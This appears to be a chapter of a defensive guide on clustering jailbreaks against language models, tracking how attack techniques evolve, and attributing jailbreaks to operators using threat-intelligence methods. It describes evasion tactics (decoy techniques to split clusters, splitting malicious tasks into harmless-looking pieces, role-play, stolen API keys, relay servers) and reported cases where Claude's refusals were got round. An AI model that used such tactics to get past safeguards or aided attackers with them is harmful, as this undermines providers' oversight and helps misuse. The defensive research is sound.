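Suppose analysts sort six jailbreaks into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the software produces {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The analysts' groups contain 6 pairs and the software's contain 7, with 4 pairs in common. Six items form 15 pairs, so chance would give an average of 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs in common. The formula uses the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32, although the software misplaced only one jailbreak.

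An ARI score can't be judged on its own, because it depends on the number and size of the groups, so it helps to compare it with a simple baseline. When Damianakis and Psounis ignored the text of their templates and grouped them only by source dataset, the ARI was 0.23, higher than the 0.137 they got with the ordinary embedding.

Clusters can also look neat because the algorithm has left out the cases that are hard to group. One algorithm produced the most clearly separated clusters in the study, but with one of the embedding models it discarded 81% of the templates as noise.

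A provider without hand-sorted examples can test whether its clusters are stable by clustering several random samples of its collection and using the ARI to check whether jailbreaks that appear in two samples are grouped the same way in both. It should also repeat the clustering with whole sources left out. Removing the largest dataset lowered the instructed embedding's score on a related measure, adjusted mutual information, from 0.51 to 0.37. A stable grouping can still be wrong, since clusters based on subject or writing style may be just as stable.

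The most practical test of a cluster is whether a defence trained on one member stops the others. *BASIS* (2026) ran a version of this test on six types of prompt injection, training a probe on each type in turn and testing it on the others. On types the probe had never seen, its log-loss (a measure of error) was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing. For this probe, the six types behaved almost like a single cluster.

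A provider running such a test on jailbreaks should include harmless prompts, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise pass. It should also include jailbreaks from other clusters. If the defence stops those equally well, the boundary between the clusters doesn't matter for that defence, though it may still matter for tracing a template's origin.

### Adding new jailbreaks as they arrive

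A provider can compare each new jailbreak with existing families and keep any that fit none of them in a separate pool. When several jailbreaks in the pool resemble one another, an analyst can decide whether they form a new family. This is more practical than clustering the whole collection again every day, which could merge or split families overnight, so that old reports would no longer match new ones.

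*GRIDAI* (2025), which describes a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, offers a useful test for whether an attack is new or a variant of a known one. An attack is a variant if it shares a method, vulnerability or structure with a known attack and a small change to an existing detection rule would catch it without breaking anything else. It is new if no rule can be adjusted in this way and it behaves unlike any known attack.

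The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* uses a pool of unfamiliar conversations to find new kinds of harm. It embeds each conversation and measures its average distance to the ten most similar examples in the classifier's training data. If that distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples, the conversation goes into the pool. The system then clusters the pool, and once a cluster has at least 30 conversations, analysts decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. After each retraining, the system recalculates the distance threshold so that it no longer treats the same material as new.

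New jailbreak techniques vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable, so Sangfor, the company that runs the system, has its staff collect them rather than rely on this method. They draw on customers, internal tests, research papers and forums, and gather at least 30 examples of each technique.

Waiting for a minimum number of examples reduces false alarms but delays the response. The method in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* has the same trade-off because it decides only after enough prompts from the new source have arrived. Analysts therefore need a way to promote a rare but dangerous case from the pool based on its severity alone.

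A new combination of known parts may also deserve attention without being a new family. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tracked 30,552 distinct prompt injections against a web-browsing agent from September 2025 to September 2026. It labelled each by attack type, position on the page and goal. New combinations of the three kept appearing throughout 2026, so a provider that treated each one as a new family would have had to keep adding families.

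### How attackers can split or pollute clusters

An attacker who knows that a provider clusters jailbreaks may try to make one family look like many. The attacker can evade near-duplicate matching by rewording the prompt until its similarity falls below the threshold, and can evade tag-based grouping by adding techniques that do nothing. If a copy of A adds three decoy techniques to A's two, its similarity to A falls to 2/5, so a threshold of 0.5 would place it outside A's family. Analysts can counter the decoys by tagging only the techniques that the prompt needs to work.

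Attackers can also make separate families merge. In the earlier example, someone who wanted A and C to look related could post B. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) tested attacks of this general kind on Malheur, an open-source program that groups malware by behaviour using single linkage. The researchers added extra actions to malware samples without changing what the samples were designed to do. When the altered samples made up 3% of the data, they could completely disrupt the clustering. This was a worst case, since the researchers assumed the attacker knew the data, the algorithm and its settings. An earlier paper, *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* by Biggio, Ariu, Pillai and others, found that attackers can also hide samples inside existing clusters.

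The malware researchers pointed out that anyone could submit samples to the public services analysts collected them from. Jailbreak collections are similarly open, because anyone can post on a forum or send in a bounty report. These collections may be even easier to pollute, since a fake jailbreak only has to look plausible if nobody tests it, while a modified malware sample still has to run.

A provider can require that a jailbreak work on at least one model before it affects the clusters, and limit how many samples each account can contribute. It can also build families from jailbreaks its own staff have verified, then assign outside submissions to those families without changing their boundaries. Avoiding single linkage removes the easiest way for an attacker to merge families, and comparing clusters from two representations can expose other attempts. An attacker who rewrites a template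 to escape text matching may leave its techniques unchanged, so a sudden rise in tiny text-based families with identical technique tags is a sign of evasion.

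## How jailbreak techniques change over time

A provider that has sorted its jailbreaks into families knows what attackers have done so far, but how much this helps against future jailbreaks depends on where new techniques come from. If attackers mostly recombine old techniques, a defence trained on those techniques should stop many jailbreaks that nobody has written yet, but it will keep falling behind if attackers keep inventing new ones.

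### Inventions or recombinations

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that new jailbreaks largely recombine earlier techniques. They used software to break down the attacks described in 32 papers, published between November 2022 and November 2024, into skills. A skill is a single move within a jailbreak, such as presenting the request as academic work. Two separately published attacks, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, both make that move.

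The software extracted 16,901 skills, which the researchers compressed into about 397 "primitives" by sparse dictionary learning. In its usual form, this method represents each skill as a list of numbers, *x*, and looks for a much smaller set of basic patterns, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, that can be added together to rebuild every skill:

*x* ≈ *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

It chooses the patterns and the weights *w* to minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₖ|), which pushes most of the weights to zero so that each skill uses only a few patterns. For instance, posing as a professor who is checking a student's answer might be 0.7 of an academic framing plus 0.4 of an appeal to authority, with every other weight at zero. A language model then writes a readable description of each pattern.

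*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tested whether old primitives could account for new attacks. The researchers built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024, then tried to use it to rebuild the skills in later ones. A later skill needed only five to seven primitives on average, according to the project's online summary. As the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, the score for how well its primitives explained later skills rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that novelty is running out.

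The result is weaker than it looks because a dictionary of this size can approximate a great many things. There are about five trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before setting the weights. A useful control would be to rebuild descriptions of something unrelated, such as ordinary advice on persuasive writing. If the dictionary did that equally well, its success with later jailbreaks would mean little. The test also covered only about three months, from the cut-off to November 2024, and some of the later attacks were probably in development before the cut-off.

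The descriptions could also make new techniques look more like old ones than they are. A language model describing an unfamiliar method will tend to use familiar terms, so it could use "appeals to authority" for both a well-known trick and a method that works for an entirely different reason.

Published attacks may also differ from private ones. Academics build on earlier papers and have to explain their methods in terms reviewers recognise, so their attacks are likely to share parts. Someone who uses an odd weakness privately has no reason to write it up. The study is therefore good evidence of how the research literature develops, but weaker evidence of what a provider will find in its traffic.

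Dabas and colleagues' training experiment depends less on descriptions. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on many combinations of primitives instead of on complete known attacks. The models became substantially better at resisting attacks they had not seen, including some spread over several messages, without refusing many more harmless requests. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more data alone did not. If new attacks had little in common with old ones, this training should not have worked so well.

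Tests on a more recent model suggest that recombination doesn't explain every new jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of internal testing on the model and its safeguards. Retesting historical jailbreaks turned up no material regressions. Systematic variations of established attacks produced no successful exploits on a benchmark of hacking tasks. But automated searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. The searches had access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker can't read. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new methods recombined parts of old ones, but testing variations of known attacks had not been enough to find them.

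A sensible provider would train on combinations of known skills and still set aside effort for open-ended search. The balance depends on how many skills the provider has yet to see.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good met a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They wanted to estimate the chance of encountering something that had never appeared in their samples. The Good–Turing estimate needs only two numbers. If a collection contains *N* jailbreaks, and *n*₁ families have exactly one member in it, then:

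chance that the next jailbreak belongs to a new family ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

If a provider has collected 2,000 jailbreaks and 30 families appear only once, the estimated chance that the next jailbreak comes from an unknown family is 30 / 2,000, or 1.5%. The provider should then expect about three such jailbreaks among the next 200.

We can see why this works by treating each of the 2,000 jailbreaks as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other member of its family was already in the collection, which is true of 30 of them (1.5%). If the next jailbreak comes from the same source in the same way, it should have about the same chance of being new.

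The estimate gives the share of future jailbreaks that will be new, not the number of unknown families. A share of 1.5% could come from one fairly common family that the provider happened to miss or from hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also treats all families alike, although one unseen technique for getting help with a biological weapon matters more than twenty for getting rude jokes.

The estimate also depends on how analysts define a family. Suppose they group the same 2,000 prompts by wording and find 900 groups with one member. The estimate rises to 45%, because many prompts that reword an old technique now count as new. Two providers can therefore compare estimates only if they use the same criteria for a new family.

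A larger problem is that Good–Turing assumes random sampling from a population that stays the same. Once a provider blocks the most common families of jailbreaks, attackers who relied on them look for other techniques, so the next 200 jailbreaks no longer come from the population that produced the first 2,000. The sample isn't random either, because it under-represents techniques that detectors miss or that their inventors keep hidden.

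Copying also distorts the estimate. If a well-known template becomes popular and adds 8,000 prompts to the collection, the estimate falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, even though attackers are as inventive as before. An attacker could deliberately lower the estimate by flooding the provider with old jailbreaks, or raise it by submitting hundreds of unusual prompts that don't work.

A provider can reduce some of these problems by counting each template only once per account and making a separate estimate for each source. It can also check the estimate against later results. Suppose it predicts that 1.5% of next month's 500 jailbreaks, or seven or eight, will be new, but 25 are. That gap is too large to explain by chance in a random sample. Either attackers have changed what they do or the provider has changed how it collects jailbreaks, and both are worth investigating.

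### From copied prompts to automated attackers

Most of the jailbreaks that researchers collected from forums in 2023 were templates that one person wrote and others copied. Attackers have since added other approaches, but they still use templates.

Automated search for jailbreaks began early, with programs such as GCG and AutoDAN. Timm and colleagues distinguish between static and dynamic methods. A dynamic method repeatedly queries the target model and adjusts the prompt based on the results. A program that rewrites a prompt once, without feedback from the target, is static, even if it uses a language model to do so.

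Automation makes unreliable jailbreaks useful. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time would fail for most people who tried it by hand, but 100 automated attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in its own tests by allowing the attacker a set number of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it resists them all. However, 100 similar prompts are easier to notice than one.

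In an attack spread over a conversation, the attacker uses each answer to work out what the model will discuss and decide what to ask next. Attackers may reuse a plan rather than specific text, so two conversations that follow the same plan can share hardly any wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes simulated attackers, based on attacks from the company's own red teams, that probe, adapt and escalate in this way.

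OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. It learns through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) and self-play (practice against an opponent), so it can keep discovering new strategies as training continues. OpenAI rated it strongest at prompt injection but later used it to generate jailbreaks too. An outsider with enough computing power could presumably train a similar model.

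Most recently, attackers have started to want models to carry out long tasks, not just give a single answer such as a recipe. To break into a network, for example, an agent has to keep cooperating with the attacker through dozens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI argues that finding a separate jailbreak for each step would take rapidly increasing effort and get poorer work from the model, so the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks that keep working throughout the task.

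Its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards switched on, it solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Older static techniques have become much less effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests, then had three other models vote on each apparent success. Disguising a request with a fixed method almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

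A fixed collection of jailbreaks can become outdated within months. OpenAI collected prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and tested newer models on them without the surrounding classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised one attacker's style. But the prompts were selected to defeat Astra's predecessors, so the improvement looks larger than it would against attackers who had practised on Astra.

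### Do ordinary users become more sophisticated?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, by Creo, Fernandez and Cebrian, examined more than two million conversations and found that the complexity of users' messages stayed almost flat over time. The researchers measured complexity in a dozen ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, how well the text compresses and how predictable it is to a language model. Sophisticated attacks in a laboratory therefore don't necessarily mean that ordinary users are becoming more skilled. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so. The researchers attribute this change to an update of the underlying model.

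Some researchers conclude that human jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that the idea of an endless arms race is wrong. They also warn that academic research may be the only source of novel, highly complex jailbreaks, so publishing one could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The study counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier rates both the user's words and the model's answer as toxic. An exchange of insults would qualify, but a polite, technical request for help with a pathogen may not, nor may an encoded one. Only one of the six collections, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show a trend. Measures of vocabulary and compression can also miss a change of method, because an attack spread over ten messages may consist of ten simple sentences.

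In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) expects attacks by dedicated adversaries to become more complex. In two years of testing, his team had responded to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks. This is compatible with Creo and colleagues' flat trend. Most people who try a jailbreak may still use the methods they used in 2023, while a few specialists develop more advanced ones. These specialists would barely affect an average over all users, but they are the people a provider most needs to follow.

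### Hours and dollars per jailbreak

The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak gives a rough measure of how far techniques have had to advance. AISI and Davies report very different times depending on the model and the subject:

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
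| One model, other harmful subjects compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

A provider can truthfully report great progress in the same week that someone posts an easy jailbreak on social media, because the report and the jailbreak can concern different subjects. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into defences.

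Safeguards against hacking requests have also improved, but testers can still get around them. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It then found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. For those rounds, OpenAI let the testers see the exact wording of its policies and, in real time, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so an outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

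Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their method probably explains most of the difference from AISI's results. They tested a fixed list of prompts and deliberately excluded dynamic attacks, whereas AISI's experts could study each failure and change their approach.

They prepared 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together by hand. Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so they worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five subjects. If it succeeded on at least half of the requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the subject's full set of 72, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied.

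| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

A failed search of 1,000 attempts still helps estimate what a jailbreak would cost. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably lower than that, so an attacker should expect to pay for many more attempts. This is the general reasoning behind estimating a minimum price for a jailbreak that nobody has found. It applies only to the kinds of combination in the toolkit, so it doesn't contradict AISI's success with other methods.

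*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. The dollar figures assume FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the true counts may be higher.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly succeeded on the same models and subjects as the random search (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match). Knowing which parts work well together made the attacks much stronger without exposing a different kind of weakness. The expert had to use the same 67 parts, so the experiment couldn't show what a person might invent.

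Newer versions of a model don't always take more effort to jailbreak. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A provider that tracked only biology would have recorded a success even though the model was no safer in the other subjects.

### Attackers who move to other models

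An attacker who finds that one model takes too much effort to break can try another. If the attacker switches to another company's model, that company may see the attempts, but nobody sees them if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it, so they may not need a jailbreak.

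An attacker who switches to an open model gives up some capability, but less than before. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap*, published by F5, which sells security products, cites an average of four months for 2026. Safeguards on open models have not caught up in the same way. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 for capability but 24th on the security index that F5 uses. Lower prices can also attract attackers. A million output tokens cost $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $25 from Claude Opus 4.8.

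The remaining gap between open and closed models still matters for some purposes. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model released in July 2026, was behind the best closed American models at hacking. Someone who needs the strongest available model for an attack therefore still has a reason to jailbreak a closed one, though someone writing ordinary fraudulent emails does not. Safeguards on closed models can also delay a dangerous ability becoming widely available at low cost. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use the time to prepare. If open models are four months behind, the buffer for a new ability may last only about that long.

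Such moves make a provider's trends hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to jailbreak a model, of whom 900 copy old templates and 100 develop their own. The provider improves its defences, and 600 of the copiers leave for open-weight models. The number of attackers has fallen by 60%, but the provider doesn't know whether the missing 600 gave up or are doing the same harm elsewhere. The share who develop their own jailbreaks has risen from 10% to 25%, so attackers appear to have become more sophisticated, although none of them has become more skilled. Counting skilled attackers separately, instead of reporting an average, would avoid that mistake.

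Attackers can also practice on open-weight models. GCG and similar programs need access to a model's internal workings, which only an open model provides. Someone can refine a technique on such a model for weeks and then try it on a closed one. The technique may not transfer, but if it does, the closed model's provider will have no record of the failed attempts that might have given an early warning.

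## Linking jailbreaks to the people who use them

A provider that wants to count skilled attackers separately from people who copy old templates has to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Security analysts call this attribution. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023), a post from the security company Mandiant, distinguishes three levels. Tactical attribution links related incidents. Operational attribution describes the kind of group behind them, such as a loose band of amateurs. Strategic attribution identifies a person, a group or the government that sponsors it. The higher levels build on tactical attribution and take far more resources, and many organisations never need them.

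### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes every step of an attack as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. Capability means tools and techniques, and infrastructure means the accounts, addresses and machines the adversary works through. Analysts draw these four features as the corners of a diamond and give each a confidence value. They leave unknown corners blank, and the adversary is usually unknown at first. They then use a corner they know to learn about another, which is called pivoting.

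Suppose a classifier flags a new template in one account. The analyst searches for the template (capability) and finds it in three other accounts. Two of these connect through the same rented server (infrastructure), and one of those has uploaded a list of embassy email addresses (victim). The analyst still doesn't know who the adversary is, but has a reason to investigate those two accounts together.

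| Corner | Evidence an AI provider may have | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Email address, phone number, payment details, language, hours of activity, what users say about themselves | The person behind a false identity, or whoever commissioned the work |
| Capability | Prompts, templates, uploaded code, instruction files | Tools and AI models used elsewhere |
| Infrastructure | Network addresses, linked accounts, servers named in code | Whether an account or access key is stolen |
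| Victim | Target lists, stolen files, stated goals | Whether the attack succeeded |

Users sometimes reveal a lot about themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of an influence campaign who used ChatGPT to polish work reports about their own security precautions. But a provider sees only part of most operations, because attackers combine AI with other tools and, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, sometimes with other companies' models.

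Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the operator, who carries out an attack, from the customer, who benefits from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had paid for the articles.

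Attackers can also use a victim's account to reach a model. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a code that works like a password and lets the provider bill the company for use. A thief can sell a stolen key or run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity then appears to come from the owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

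### From provisional clusters to named groups

Mandiant uses provisional clusters to track related activity before it knows who is responsible. Berninger (2019) explains in *Going ATOMIC* that each cluster starts as a set of directly linked traces, labelled UNC, for "uncategorized", and a number. A cluster can grow, merge with another or become a named group. In March 2019 Mandiant had 50 named groups and thousands of clusters. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached many organisations through a software supplier, Mandiant published its findings under the label UNC2452. Defenders could use those findings for many months before Mandiant merged the cluster with a known group, APT29.

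Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, sets minimum conditions for each stage. A cluster normally needs at least two related events and a written reason for connecting them. To promote it to a temporary group, analysts must be confident that a single actor is responsible, usually after watching the activity for at least six months. A named group requires strong evidence from several reliable sources on all four corners of the diamond. Where Anthropic keeps prompts for only 30 days, its analysts would have to rely on flagged conversations and their own notes to follow an actor for six months.

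Analysts should state their confidence separately for each conclusion. Collier and Ronis give the example of a team that is confident a Russian state sponsor was behind an operation but less sure which Russian group carried it out. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* sets out three labels for links between activity and a group: "Confirmed" for full confidence, "Suspected" for moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence. A single overlap, or a similarity in generic techniques, may justify only "Possible Association".

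Before settling on a confidence level, an analyst needs to consider other explanations. If five accounts send the same unusual prompt through the same network address, they may belong to one person, but they may also belong to colleagues, customers of one reseller, or strangers who found the prompt in a private chat group. The accounts' behavior can help distinguish these cases. A reseller's customers would probably have unrelated goals, while colleagues might share a goal and working hours but write in different styles. Unit 42 also looks for evidence against a single actor, such as a sudden change in methods or targets.

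Caltagirone and colleagues warn that analysts may group unrelated incidents because the attackers used the same public tool or hosting company. Once a group includes an unrelated incident, that incident's features can lead analysts to add more. Analysts therefore need to re-examine their groups from time to time and split any that combine unrelated incidents.

### One actor, several names

Security companies choose their own names for threat actors. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. In June 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* introduced a list, made with the security company CrowdStrike, that matches the two companies' names for actors they both track. The list does not set a common naming standard, which CrowdStrike considers impractical.

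Threat actors keep gaining new names. In July 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renamed APT29 as ICE RELIC. The new scheme replaced two that Google had inherited from separate teams, and Google kept the old names searchable.

Matching names for actors is harder than matching names for malware. Two antivirus companies can check whether they have given different names to the same file, but two companies tracking an actor may have seen different incidents. For this reason, Google considers exact comparisons rarely possible. Collier and Ronis describe how the name "Winnti" became vaguer as organisations used inconsistent methods to apply it. An AI provider that adopts another company's name for an actor should therefore record the incidents and evidence behind that decision.

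### Evidence in the AI companies' own reports

Anthropic gives each actor it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number. GTG-14022 was a China-based operation that turned 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings on dissidents and other supposed threats to stability. Anthropic linked two clusters of accounts through shared infrastructure and had high confidence that they belonged to the same actor. It had only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor for government clients and not a state body. The briefings suggested government clients because they used official terminology and some recommended action that only a state could take.

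Jailbreaking played a small part. The actor told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government, though many harmless users also assign a model a role. In another Chinese case, GTG-14021, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Anthropic linked the accounts in this case to police and state security bodies through the work done on them, which included an internal manual on using AI and queries to a government surveillance database.

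An Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into harmless-looking pieces across smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the 16 organisations to one actor, so outsiders can't assess that link.

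Role-play, repeated prompting and splitting up tasks are too common to identify the person using them. Anthropic's investigators also no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a state or a large team, because AI now lets individuals do work that used to need many specialists.

OpenAI has also used evidence from outside its own service. OpenAI (2025) linked accounts developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. In the phishing case with the reused email address, OpenAI found overlaps with two groups that other security companies track, UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. OpenAI also observed that the activity fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence, but this is much less specific evidence than the email address.

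Readers can check some of the technical traces Anthropic publishes, such as domain names and server addresses, but not the private conversations and account records behind many of its conclusions. An attribution is more convincing when someone else has reached it from different evidence. For example, the research project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

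The evidence is weaker for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. It cites an operator who spoke Russian, and methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage. These clues are stronger evidence of a Russian connection than of a link to Midnight Blizzard in particular. If the analysts started from the public reporting, their agreement with it adds little independent support.

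### Storm-2139: jailbreaks as a service

Attribution is harder when the person using a jailbreak bought it from someone else. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold access, with detailed instructions for producing prohibited material. Much of the output was sexual imagery, including fake intimate images of celebrities. According to Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, the network used custom software and relay servers to get around the safeguards.

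Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who generated the images. Two users with identical bypass software might therefore share only a supplier. Caltagirone and colleagues advise analysts to choose evidence that suits the question, because features that reveal who wrote a tool may not reveal who used it.

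In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US court, which allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. When the court made the filings public in January 2025, members of the operation speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some sent Microsoft's lawyers information about other members, and others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

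Information from rivals needs careful checking, because an informant may want to harm a competitor or divert suspicion. Unit 42 rates each source's reliability from A to F and, separately, the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. An informant with a grudge may be an unreliable source and still supply a server address that an analyst can verify.

### Why a shared template is weak evidence

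The value of a match between two accounts depends on how often unrelated accounts match. An analyst can calculate this with Bayes' rule:

new odds = prior odds × (chance of a match if one person runs both accounts / chance of a match if different people do)

Suppose the odds that two jailbreaking accounts have the same operator are 1 to 10,000 before an analyst compares their prompts. The analyst then finds that both accounts use a public template that 20% of unrelated jailbreakers also use. Even if the same operator would always use the template on both accounts, the match would multiply the odds by only 1 / 0.2 = 5. That would raise them to 1 to 2,000, a probability of about 0.05%, so the two accounts almost certainly have different operators.

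A private template that only 0.01% of unrelated jailbreakers use can multiply the odds by up to 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000, which makes them even:

| Evidence | Odds multiply by at most | Highest resulting odds | Probability of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Public template (20%) | 5 | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Private template (0.01%) | 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Private template and an independent match found in 1% of unrelated accounts | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

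Counting accounts gives the same result. Suppose the first account's operator runs ten others, and other people own 100,000 accounts. If all ten use the public template, they share it with about 20,000 unrelated accounts. If all ten use the private template, they share it with only about ten, so a matching account is equally likely to belong to the operator or to a stranger.

These factors are upper limits because one person may use different templates on different accounts. If the operator would reuse the private template only half the time, the match multiplies the odds by 5,000, and the probability falls to about 33%.

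The last row of the table also holds only if the two matches are independent. Customers of a service like Storm-2139 might share both a template and a relay server because they bought them together, and multiplying the two factors would then count the same evidence twice.

Analysts must also compare suspects with other jailbreakers rather than with all users. If one user in 2,000 is a jailbreaker, a template that 20% of jailbreakers use appears in only 0.01% of all accounts, so an analyst who used all users as the comparison would mistake a popular public template for a rare private one. Once somebody posts a private template on a public forum, it becomes less rare, and later matches are much weaker evidence than earlier ones.

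Mandiant uses the same principle in software that suggests which clusters might belong together. Berninger describes a score that gives more weight to traces few groups share, such as custom malware, and almost none to common methods such as targeted phishing. To tune the score, the company split well-known groups into thousands of artificial clusters and tested whether the software could match those from the same group. An AI provider could test its own methods this way, using accounts whose operators it already knows.

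### False flags and mistaken identity

An attacker can plant evidence that points to somebody else, which analysts call a false flag. Copying another group's template takes almost no effort, and a language model can help an attacker write in another language. Unit 42 therefore considers whether an attacker might have chosen victims to implicate another group. Users' claims about themselves are also unreliable without other evidence. In Anthropic's case GTG-17001, a user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. In three Iranian influence operations, by contrast, users named their own institutions, and official document footers and public sources supported their claims.

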